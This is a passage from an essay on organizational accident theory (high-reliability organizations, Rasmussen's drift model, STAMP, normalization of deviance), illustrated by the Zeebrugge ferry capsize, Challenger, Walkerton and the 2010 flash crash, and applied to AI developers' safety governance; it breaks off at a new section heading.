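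This argument works better for air traffic control than for carriers, where events on deck could move too fast for anyone to consult a superior. But Dulac and colleagues raise a different doubt about carriers, which is that their landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

Even the sailor's power to stop flights is safer to use in some settings than in others. Stopping is nearly always safe on a carrier, because there is little other traffic nearby. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. They were right to break off, but no single pilot or controller could see the whole situation, so the remedy had to be better procedures or a different layout.

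These organizations also had the advantage of working with technology that changed slowly and that their people understood almost completely. NASA, by contrast, flew the Space Shuttle with more than 3,000 waivers for potential problems that it had not fully resolved. AI developers are closer to NASA, since their models change quickly and nobody fully understands how they work.

High reliability is also expensive. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, lists extra costs for auditing, testing, training, monitoring and spare staff, and warns that these conflict with pressure to cut spending. Rasmussen and Batstone note that most businesses would see a carrier's overlapping checks as inefficient and would probably let them weaken over time.

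### When the routine is wrong

According to Rochlin and colleagues, experienced carrier crews "monitor for deviations" from the correct routine. This works only if people agree on what the correct routine is. When a specification is wrong, a reliable organization may still carry it out very consistently. If the Navy had issued the wrong weight for a new type of aircraft, a dozen listeners would have heard the setting they expected, and each would have confirmed it.

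Leveson and colleagues object that high-reliability organization (HRO) theory treats reliability and safety as the same thing, when reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design have a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures, yet one still had a catastrophic accident. A well-designed system can also stay safe when parts of it fail. The two goals can conflict. The Navy could make carrier landings safer by allowing only the best pilots to land, and only in perfect weather, but this would make the carrier much less useful for combat training.

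This dispute is partly about the meaning of "reliability". Engineers define it as meeting a specification, whereas the Berkeley researchers often used it to mean avoiding catastrophes, which is much closer to safety. But under either definition, a crew's checks can't catch a wrong number if they all rely on it.

Something similar happened at Cerro Grande. Before the fire, Powell rated how difficult it would be to control, scoring each factor 1, 2 or 3. He used this scale correctly, but the National Park Service scale ran 1, 3, 5. The wrong version was on the internet, and none of the five federal agencies that manage such fires had noticed. Powell's total indicated low to moderate difficulty. On the correct scale, the same judgments would have indicated moderate to high difficulty, which called for more firefighters, and Powell was not qualified to lead a fire of high difficulty. As with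 Mars Polar Lander, whether anyone departed from the specification depends on which document is treated as the specification. The rating was only one of several causes, which included the wind and the delay in sending help.

Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that the five habits include doubting the specification itself. The nuclear workers who looked beyond their blueprints were doing that. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* describes people in high-reliability organizations as constantly worried that errors of analysis are already built into their work. At Cerro Grande there were warnings that the rating was too low. Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks, and the crew struggled to put out part of the first strip they burned. The crew could have realized that this fire was harder to control than expected without discovering the mistake in the scale.

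But people can also see such a warning and dismiss it because nothing seems to be broken. In the 1970s, staff in Ford's recall office knew that the Pinto, a small car, sometimes caught fire when another car hit it from behind at low speed. Weick says they saw no need for a recall because they could not find a "traceable cause". In fact, bolts on the rear axle were puncturing the fuel tank. AI companies face a similar problem when a model passes its tests but seems wrong to some of the people who try it, as happened at OpenAI in 2025.

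### Decisions made before anyone uses the system

Even operators who recognize a bad specification may have no power to change it. *Machine Failing* argues that both Perrow's theory and HRO theory, as scholars have applied them to military software, concentrate on what happens after a system enters service and neglect the earlier stages, when officials order the software and contractors design it. The article cites a study of military aviation accidents that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions in the concept stage. Contractors for the US military typically follow a *waterfall* model, writing all the requirements first and then designing, building and testing the system in sequence. Users mostly give their views near the end, when changes are difficult and expensive.

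One of its cases is the *Vincennes*, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out by comparing successive readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used earlier systems in the Vietnam War, had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s without success. He recalls that the Navy discussed the written requirements at a single meeting lasting a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

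The criticism applies better to HRO research than to Perrow, who counted design among the sources of failure and held the builder of the Three Mile Island reactor partly responsible. *Machine Failing* also overstates its case in discussing a Patriot air-defence battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi missile in 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers at a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's computer tracked targets less accurately the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on that long.

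The article concludes that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure. Yet finding out how long crews actually left the computer running is the kind of attention to operations that Weick and colleagues recommend. The crews worked for the Army, though, and a contractor, Raytheon, supplied the software, so good habits in one organization were not enough. Roberts acknowledges that researchers in her field have done little work on how organizations that depend on each other can fail together. *Machine Failing* recommends involving users from the start and revising the software repeatedly, and finds that this approach reduced risks when the US Air Force used it for software in the 2021 Kabul airlift.

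## The Zeebrugge ferry and Rasmussen's account of drift and blame

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with her bow doors open, flooded and capsized. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk for decades, used the accident to explain how people in separate organizations can each make ordinary decisions that together make a disaster possible. His model covers everyone from lawmakers to the crew on deck, whereas researchers studying high-reliability organizations had mostly looked at one organization at a time. Leveson later based STAMP partly on Rasmussen's model.

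### How several departments prepared one accident

The *Herald* carried cars and trucks on long decks with no walls across them, so that vehicles could drive on at one end and off at the other. Water on such a deck runs to the lower side and tips the ship further. The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, was supposed to close the bow doors, but he had fallen asleep in his cabin. The first officer, Leslie Sabel, had to make sure somebody closed them. He thought he saw Stanley coming and went up to the bridge. The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from there. The ship left her berth at 18:05, according to *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* (Sekine, 2022), and within half an hour she was lying on her side just outside the harbour. A British government summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the death toll at 193.

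Rasmussen's causal diagram of the accident, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), starts much earlier than the actions of the two or three men who seem to be at fault in this telling. It begins in six places: ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. Justice Barry Sheen's inquiry for the British government describes most of these branches in detail.

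Several decisions made the ship less stable. Its designers had analysed its stability, but the shipyard then added heavy equipment. Trucking companies routinely sent vehicles that weighed more than declared, and passenger staff sometimes let too many people aboard.

The berth at Zeebrugge added to the problem. The company had ordered the ship for the route to Calais, where a two-level ramp served both vehicle decks at once. Zeebrugge had a single-level ramp that could not reach the upper deck at the highest tides. When managers moved the *Herald* there, her crew had to pump seawater into tanks at the front to lower the bow. They had not finished emptying the tanks when she sailed, so the open doors were closer to the water than usual.

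Managers also wanted ships to leave promptly, and they gave the Zeebrugge route fewer officers than the Calais one. Sabel had orders to be on the bridge 15 minutes before departure, when he might still be needed at the doors. Lewry had orders to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem.

Rasmussen argues that the people who made these decisions could not see how they would combine, though an analyst can see it afterwards. Whoever transferred the ship was thinking about the timetable, and the trucking companies were thinking about freight.

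Zeebrugge was partly a malfunction, because Stanley and Sabel did not do what their orders required. It was also partly a case of specification-level harm, because Lewry followed the company's order about reports and that order was unsafe.

### Laws go down and information comes back up

Rasmussen arranges the people who control a dangerous process in levels. Governments pass laws, and regulators and industry associations turn them into rules. Companies adapt the rules to their own equipment, managers make plans, and staff carry out the work. Information has to travel back up through logs, incident reports and safety reviews, so that people at each level can tell whether their decisions are working. This is a feedback loop, like a thermostat measuring a room's temperature before it turns on the heating. Rasmussen writes, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

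The levels also change at different speeds. Technology changes fastest, management more slowly and law slowest. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write a detailed safety rule, so they came to rely more on a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards. A general duty leaves the details to people who know the workplace, but it works only if they understand the hazard and someone outside can check on them.

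When Rasmussen mapped accidents involving ferries and supertankers, he found failures at every level, from captains to lawmakers. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition weakened the insurers and national authorities that should have held owners to a standard. Owners influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships, and the two groups did not keep lawmakers properly informed. Designers and shipyards kept relying on established practice while the technology changed, and captains got too little guidance. After one Scandinavian ferry accident, a marine safety official said on television that safety might decline because banks and investors were increasingly running the ships.

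### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of acceptable (in particular, safe) performance. People vary how they work in small ways, which he compares to the random movements of gas molecules. But managers encourage the cheaper variations and workers prefer the easier ones, and both pressures push practice towards the limit of safe work. Rasmussen calls this *migration*, and later writers call it *drift*.

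People often fail to notice drift because dangerous systems have several layers of defence. If somebody weakens one layer, the others still prevent an accident. How far a person can safely weaken one layer therefore depends on what other people have done to the rest, which that person usually can't see. In 1983 a sister ship of the *Herald* left Dover with her doors open, also because the assistant bosun was asleep, and came to no harm.

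In Perrow's normal accident, several small failures happen to interact. Rasmussen, by contrast, cites court reports on Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as evidence that the failures behind such disasters were not independent, because the same cost pressure had been weakening all the defences. He concludes that preventing the act that set off an accident would probably only have delayed it. Marais and Leveson describe Bhopal in the same way in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*. The Indian government blamed faulty maintenance for the leak, which killed at least 2,000 people, but over many years the plant had reached a state in which almost any change from routine could have caused a disaster.

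The earlier Dover incident supports this view of Zeebrugge, but the general claim is hard to test because nearly every company is under pressure to cut costs and most never have a disaster. Showing that a company is drifting requires measuring how close it is to the boundary before the accident, and Rasmussen admits that methods for doing this outside well-structured plants such as power stations still needed research.

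Rasmussen's model suggests that a wider safety margin may not last, since people tend to use it up, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. Safety campaigns help only while somebody keeps them going. He therefore thinks it more promising to find the boundary, show it to the people doing the work and let them practise near it.

Large internet companies do something like this to prevent outages. Kroll and colleagues describe the "error budget", an amount of downtime that managers agree in advance to tolerate. Once a service has used up its budget, its engineers can hold back new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but must then accept a formal review. Kroll and colleagues think this works because the managers committed themselves before they had a product to ship. The example is encouraging, but harm to other people isn't necessarily as easy to measure as downtime, and it doesn't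 necessarily cost the company money.

### Drawing an AcciMap

Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung developed the *AcciMap* to show decisions at every level in one diagram. Rasmussen's example is a truck that ran off a road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply.

The analyst begins with the critical event, here the loss of control over a dangerous cargo, and sets out the physical events around it. Snow was falling and another truck was blocking the road, which left a narrow path. The driver was going too fast, the truck went into the ditch, a boulder ruptured the tank, and the oil reached the reservoir. For each step the analyst asks which earlier decision made it possible, places that decision on the level of the people who made it, and draws a line between the two. The same question then applies to that decision. A simplified version looks like this:

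| Level | Entries for the oil spill |
|---|---|
| Government | National transport policy and budget |
| Regulators and associations | Rules on dangerous goods, tanks and roads |
| Local government | Road planning, maintenance and staffing |
| Companies | Delivery schedules, competition, the supplier's tank design |
| Events and people's actions | High speed, truck in the ditch, ruptured tank |
| Equipment and surroundings | Difficult terrain, a boulder by the road |

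Many of these entries are neither errors nor failures. Even a normal delivery schedule can belong on the map, which makes the method useful for studying specification-level harm. Researchers have since drawn AcciMaps of many accidents, including the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

An AcciMap does not show how much each decision mattered. It puts a national budget and a driver's speed in the same kind of box, although slowing down might have prevented the spill and a larger budget might have made no difference. Two analysts can also draw different maps of the same accident, since each has to judge which connections are real.

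### Two tests of the model

Kim Vicente and Klaus Christoffersen tested Rasmussen's model in *The Walkerton E. coli Outbreak* (2006). In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a shallow well in Walkerton, Ontario. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. For years, the town's water operators had added too little chlorine and written false readings in their logs. They thought the water was safe and drank it themselves. The province had cut its environment ministry's budget and stopped testing town water in its own laboratories. Private laboratories took over the testing, but the province did not require them to report bad results to the authorities.

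Vicente and Christoffersen compared the public inquiry's findings on the Walkerton outbreak with Rasmussen's model and found that the outbreak fitted it. The model predicts that decisions at every level contribute to an accident, that people get poor feedback about the effects of their decisions, and that pressures to reduce cost and effort wear down the defences over a long period.

Cassano-Piche, Vicente and Jamieson reached a similar result in a 2009 paper on bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a cattle disease that spread through British herds in the 1980s and later killed people who had eaten infected beef. Cattle caught it from feed made with the remains of other cattle. The government banned such feed for cattle in 1988, but more than 40,000 animals born after the ban still fell ill, largely because mills that also made pig and poultry feed contaminated the cattle feed. The disease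 took about five years to appear, so officials did not learn until years later that cattle were still being infected.

These results support the model only weakly. Both teams started from a known disaster and a long official report, and neither looked for the same pattern in places where no disaster had happened. Some of the model's predictions, such as that several people at different levels would contribute, would fit almost any large accident. Ignorance also contributed a good deal to BSE, since officials did not realize how little contaminated feed could infect a cow. Downer's idea of an epistemic accident may explain this better than drift does. Marais and Leveson also report that, for their computer model of the Walkerton outbreak, just deciding which variables mattered took them a long time.

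### Where the search for a cause stops

Rasmussen had made his argument about blame earlier, in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990). An investigator works backwards from the harm. Every cause has causes of its own, so nothing in the events determines where to stop. Investigators have to use a *stop rule*, which they rarely state. According to Rasmussen, they stop when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find a cause they know how to cure.

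His example is a house fire attributed to a short circuit. People who live among wooden houses with exposed wiring will probably accept this explanation, while people who live in brick houses may ask why the fuse did not blow and how the flames spread from the wire. Both groups have the same facts, but they differ in what they consider normal, and they do not look for causes among normal things. Where investigators stop also depends on the cure they have in mind, so an instructor may stop at a gap in training and a designer at a badly placed switch.

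Someone who wants to assign responsibility uses a different stop rule. The search ends at a person who made an error and seemed to be in control of their actions. The law traditionally accepts that people lack control if somebody physically forces them or if they have an epileptic seizure. Rasmussen asks whether psychological conditions should count as well. Workers develop habits that suit their ordinary work, and on an unusual day those habits can cause an accident.

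Planners and managers shaped the conditions in which those habits formed, and they usually had more time to think and more options. Rasmussen argues that they were often more in control than the operator. But their decisions were normal, so an investigator tracing abnormal events has no reason to stop at them. These decisions also tend to lie on a side branch, away from the main sequence of events. The investigator therefore traces the accident to the operator without noticing the planners' role.

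His 1997 paper adds that practically nobody follows instructions exactly. People who write rules usually consider one task at a time, but workers have to do several at once. Public employees can even strike by following every rule. So after an accident, an investigator can nearly always find someone close to the event who broke a rule.

### Whether this dissolves responsibility

Sheen's inquiry only partly fits the argument. It blamed Lewry, Sabel and Stanley, but Sheen also accused the owners of "staggering complacency", as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Judge Blames 'Sloppiness' in Ferry Wreck* (1987). An investigator with a broad enough brief can evidently find fault beyond the crew.

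The penalties fit Rasmussen's argument better. Sheen's court suspended the certificates of Lewry and Sabel. Prosecutors later charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter, but the judge stopped the trial in 1990. To convict the company, the prosecution had to show that one person senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. It could not, because the decisions were spread across so many people that no single manager had made enough of them to be guilty.

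The obvious worry about Rasmussen's account is that it lets everyone use cost pressure as a defence. If cost pressure excuses the bosun, it can also excuse his manager, who had competitors to worry about, and the regulator, whose budget was set by politicians. Rasmussen adds to this worry by describing accidents as the product of many people's normal efforts to be cost-effective.

But explaining a decision does not excuse it. Whether a person could have known better and acted differently varies across the decisions on the map. Captains had asked the ferry company for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. In 1985 one manager replied by asking whether they also needed an indicator to tell them if the storekeeper was awake and sober. The company installed such lights within days of the disaster. Whoever refused the request had been warned and could have fixed the problem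 cheaply, so the pressure to save money is a poor excuse. The person who moved the ship to Zeebrugge may deserve no blame. The water operators at Walkerton did drift, but they would have noticed that they were writing down false numbers.

Blame is harder to assign when nobody knew enough to deserve much of it. It then makes more sense to hold the organization responsible for not giving anyone the job of finding out. British law moved in this direction with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A court can now convict a company of manslaughter if the way its senior managers ran it played a substantial part in a gross breach of its duty of care.

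Blame also discourages reporting. According to Marais and Leveson, when American aviation authorities promised not to prosecute pilots who reported near-collisions, reports tripled. After they withdrew the promise, reports fell to about a sixth. Britain responded to Zeebrugge partly by setting up a separate Marine Accident Investigation Branch in 1989, which investigates to prevent accidents and leaves blame to the courts. Sekine considers the disaster a major reason for the International Safety Management Code, which requires shipping companies to have a system for managing safety. Under the code, somebody on shore must have direct access to top management, which gives a captain who wants lights another way to get the request there.

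### STAMP and accidents without failures

Rasmussen treated safety as a problem of control. Leveson applied this idea to machines and software as well as people. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control over a system's behaviour, whether or not anything fails. Slides on the method, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, describe safety as a control problem "rather than just a reliability problem".

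An analysis starts from a *safety constraint*, a condition that must always hold for the system to stay safe. A *controller*, which may be a person, a computer or an organization, enforces the constraint through *control actions* and receives *feedback* about what is happening. It also has a *process model*, its picture of the system's current state. Many accidents happen because this picture is wrong, and the controller takes an action that would have been right in a different situation.

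In the *Herald*'s departure, the safety constraint was that the ship must not go to sea with her bow doors open. The captain was the controller, and his control action was the order to sail. He got no direct feedback about the doors, because under the company's orders, silence counted as a report that all was well. In his process model, the doors were closed, and given that belief, sailing on time was the correct decision.

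If Stanley had been awake but an officer had sent him to help an injured passenger, and Sabel had gone to the bridge when his orders required, everyone would have followed instructions and the captain would still have sailed with the doors open. The analysis would be the same, because it doesn't depend on anyone having failed.

An analyst can also do this before an accident, by asking when the order to sail would be unsafe. It would be unsafe if the captain gave it while the doors were open or before the crew had emptied the bow tanks. Each answer leads to a requirement, such as a light on the bridge that shows whether the doors are open, or a lock that stops the engines from driving the ship forward while they are. Regulators could require this kind of hazard analysis before they approve a system.

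The requirement has to be exact. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with a relief valve and a spare. The operator ordered the main valve to open, and the lights indicated that it had. But their wiring showed only that the valve was receiving power, and it had stayed shut. Believing it was open, the operator did not open the spare, and the system exploded. A similar light had misled the operators at Three Mile Island. The spare made matters worse, because engineers trusted it and did not check the wiring.

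The same questions apply higher up, to the ferry company, which was also a controller. Its control actions included standing orders and timetables, and its feedback included the captains' requests for lights. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* calls the whole arrangement a hierarchical safety control structure.

STAMP covers specification-level harm better than Perrow's theory or HRO theory because analysts who use it look for missing or mistaken constraints, among other things. Its breadth is also a weakness, since an analyst can always name a missing constraint afterwards, so the test of the model is whether it helps people find hazards in advance. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that such help is needed because most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and assume too narrow a range of causes.

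### Doubts about using STAMP for AI

Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP for AI systems but are not sure it will work. They accept Leveson's answer to the complaint that every new safeguard adds complexity. In her view, a safeguard helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. She thinks redesigning the system so that the hazard cannot arise is better still.

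One of their doubts is about specification. Engineers can write down what a ferry door should do, but developers often specify an AI system by giving it examples, and it is unclear whether the method needs to change to deal with this. It might, because a sensor can detect whether a bow door is open, but no sensor measures whether a chatbot has given somebody bad advice.

They also ask whether social and ethical harms lose something when engineers translate them into constraints. An analyst has to replace a broad concern, such as fair treatment, with something narrower that can be checked. The more detailed the resulting model, the more readily people may assume that a system that passes the analysis is safe. A period without accidents can't show that there are no hazards. According to research that Kroll and colleagues cite, people who work on AI have trouble connecting controls on individual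 components with hazards in the whole system, and say that their employers' incentives make this harder.

These are reasons to be careful about what a completed analysis proves, but not reasons to skip it.

### Following every safety process and still drifting

Rasmussen explains why practice moves away from the rules, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the rules can change too. She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings that had stiffened in the cold.

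The joint's design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When engineers found that hot gas had eroded some seals, they recorded the damage, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew again and came back safely, which made the next approval easier. The night before the last launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in such cold weather. By then they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. The people involved were competent and sincerely believed they were within the limits, because the limits had shifted a little with each flight.

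Drift complicates the test for specification-level harm, which uses the specification as it stood before the accident. A practice may comply with the rules in force on the day of the accident but break the rules of five years earlier. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run, and it collapsed.

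Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because drift happens through those processes. They describe four mechanisms behind this drift.

*Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle. In AI, it comes from competition between companies and rivalry between the United States and China. *False assurance from prior success* means treating the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety. If a model passes its tests and nothing bad happens after release, its developers take this as proof that both the model and the tests are good, and they carry that confidence over to the next model.

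*Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's term for how an ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Testers may report a problem but have no power to delay a release. The last item on the list is the *erosion of independent oversight*. AI companies largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, and outsiders find it increasingly hard to check the results because most of the expertise is inside the companies.

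For this last mechanism, Barkett and colleagues rely on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor gave false readings. It began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and managers at the FAA overruled engineers who raised concerns.

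The 737 MAX illustrates weak oversight, but it is a poor example of sincere people following the rules, because Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. *Challenger* supports the claim about full compliance much better.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. The full evidence for normalization exists only after a disaster, so they cannot show that it is happening in AI companies now. Resignations by safety researchers or changes to a company's safety policy may be signs of drift, or of people learning and adapting under difficult conditions. An engineer can measure erosion on an O-ring, but often nobody can tell whether an odd response from a model is a warning or normal behaviour. AI companies are also more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, and several publish work on the subject. Barkett and colleagues reply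 that awareness doesn't help much if incentives stay the same, though they concede that this is hard to verify.

Another weakness is that they picked all three cases by outcome, as researchers on high-reliability organizations did. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. A company that recognizes itself in all four mechanisms therefore still does not know how much danger it is in.

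They do propose a way to tell drift from learning before anything goes wrong. Most large AI companies publish their safety policies and revise them. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, but if it is drifting, they should follow competitors' releases and become more permissive. Anyone can carry out this test with public documents, although a company that loosens a rule soon after a rival's launch may have real safety evidence for doing so. They also recommend that a developer widen access to a new model only when there is positive evidence that it is safe, which would restore the burden of proof that NASA's managers reversed. They further recommend that the people who can halt a release not answer to those who want to ship it.

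## The flash crash of 2010 and trading programs that followed their instructions

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 or 6 percent in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The AI Incident Database lists the crash, although most of the trading programs involved followed rules written by people and had not learned from data as today's AI models do. The crash is the clearest case of automated agents causing harm by interacting, because nearly all of them followed their owners' instructions.

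### The afternoon of 6 May

In October 2010, staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues, quotes the report at length. The two works are not independent, since all four economists had worked for the CFTC and CFTC staff drew on an early version of their paper.

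Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall in share prices. Waddell & Reed used a program that was instructed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

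Early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often but hold little at any moment. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active of these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, roughly a twentieth of what Waddell & Reed was selling. As their holdings neared that level, they resold contracts, often to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 but added only about 200 to their holdings. Other firms bought E-minis cheaply while selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

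By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level.

Some individual shares behaved much more strangely. In the 20 minutes after 2:40, people and programs made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of moments before. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, give the example of Accenture, a consulting firm, whose shares went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes. Some traders had posted token offers to buy at one cent, never expecting anyone to accept, and for a moment no better offers remained.

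### How selling in proportion to volume feeds itself

The 9 percent rule was a precaution. A market with heavy trading can usually absorb a large order, so a seller who takes a small, fixed share of the volume should hardly disturb the price. But the volume included the program's own sales and every resale of the contracts it had sold.

Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and the program starts by selling 900. The table shows how many contracts the program sells each minute, depending on how many times each of them changes hands within that minute, including the program's sale.

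| Minute | Changes hands once | 6 times | 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |

If each contract changes hands *m* times, every contract the program sells in one minute adds 0.09 × *m* contracts to its sales in the next. While that product is below 1, sales level off. Once *m* passes about 11, sales keep growing until the order is complete. The extra volume comes from traders reselling the same contracts, not from new buyers, so the program sells fastest when volume is least reliable as a measure of how much the market can absorb.

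The real program did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, roughly 2,700 a minute. The whole order took about 20 minutes, so it must have sold the other 40,000 at roughly twice that rate, while prices were recovering. A program that took account of price might have done the opposite. According to the joint report, the same firm had earlier sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using a mixture of people and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume.

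The seller's instructions were flawed by the test for specification-level harm, because a program that followed them perfectly would still have sold into a collapsing market. The high-frequency traders' programs are harder to fault. It is sensible for any single firm to limit its holdings, and this did damage only because many firms did it at once. Nobody had specified how all the firms' programs should behave together.

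### Disputes about the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the emphasis on Waddell & Reed. Waddell & Reed made less than 5 percent of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts as the market rose. CME Group also argued that its safeguards "operated as designed" and that its markets functioned properly throughout.

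The 5 percent figure is evidence against the idea that the program alone drove the last part of the fall, but it may partly reflect the program's one-minute delay. In the right-hand column of the table, the program's 1,872 sales in the second minute are less than 6 percent of that minute's trading because volume has grown so much since the minute before. The figure also leaves out the resales that each of the program's sales set off. CME Group had an interest in the answer, since it runs the market where the fall began.

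Waddell & Reed defended itself similarly. CNNMoney (2010) quoted its statement that the trades were part of the normal operation of its funds and that it did not intend to disrupt the markets. The firm believed it was one of more than 250 firms trading E-minis at the time, according to InvestmentNews' *Waddell & Reed* (2010). Both points may be true. An ordinary trade can help cause a crash, and the presence of the other firms explains how the selling spread.

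Kirilenko and colleagues studied the high-frequency traders, whom many people had first blamed for the crash. They compared the firms' second-by-second trading on 6 May with that of the previous three days and found that the relationship between the firms' holdings and prices did not change during the crash. Shortly before the pause, the firms quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell considerably further as they did so. This fits the view that high-frequency traders amplified the fall but did not start it, although Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that their statistics prove causation. If that view is right, programs that had been harmless the day before did damage on 6 May without behaving any differently, and nobody could have found the danger by testing one of them alone.

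One part of the system did malfunction. The New York Stock Exchange's public price data ran more than 20 seconds late on average for several shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if the public data differed from the faster data they bought directly, and those systems stopped, leaving even fewer buyers. The regulators did not think these pauses played a dominant role, but Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, cite later researchers who consider the delays critical.

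### From Waddell & Reed to Navinder Sarao

The joint report described the seller without naming it, but officials confirmed its identity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010). A finance professor told the newspaper that the trade was "sloppy order execution". The owner of one high-frequency trading firm titled his open letter "Waddell Stupidity Caused The Crash", according to Themis Trading's *The Internalizers and The Flash Crash; Let’s Talk Real Villains* (2010). Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, disagreed, writing in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

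In April 2015, five years after the crash, British police arrested a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his bedroom in his parents' house in London. CFTC (2015) accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a little above the current price, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them, and moved the orders whenever the price moved. The orders made it look as though heavy selling was coming, and Sarao traded on the price changes that followed.

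He admitted all of this in 2016. On the day of the crash, his program's orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all offers to sell, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In a separate criminal case, he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of prison, partly because he had helped prosecutors with other cases, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported. He had already spent four months in jail.

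Sarao was guilty of spoofing, but that does not show he caused the crash. The CFTC claimed only that he contributed to the conditions that led to it. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he used the program on more than 400 trading days without another crash like this one. Aldrich and colleagues checked whether large orders far from the current price normally affect later prices and found little or no relationship. They think it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash, and add that he could not have foreseen it even if they did. They concede that nobody can rule out that some programs reacted to his orders.

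Even if Sarao's orders did trigger the crash, that would not explain why a few false orders could wipe $1 trillion off share prices. They could do so because of how the other programs responded to one another. A different large order might have had the same effect on another volatile day.

### Which theory fits

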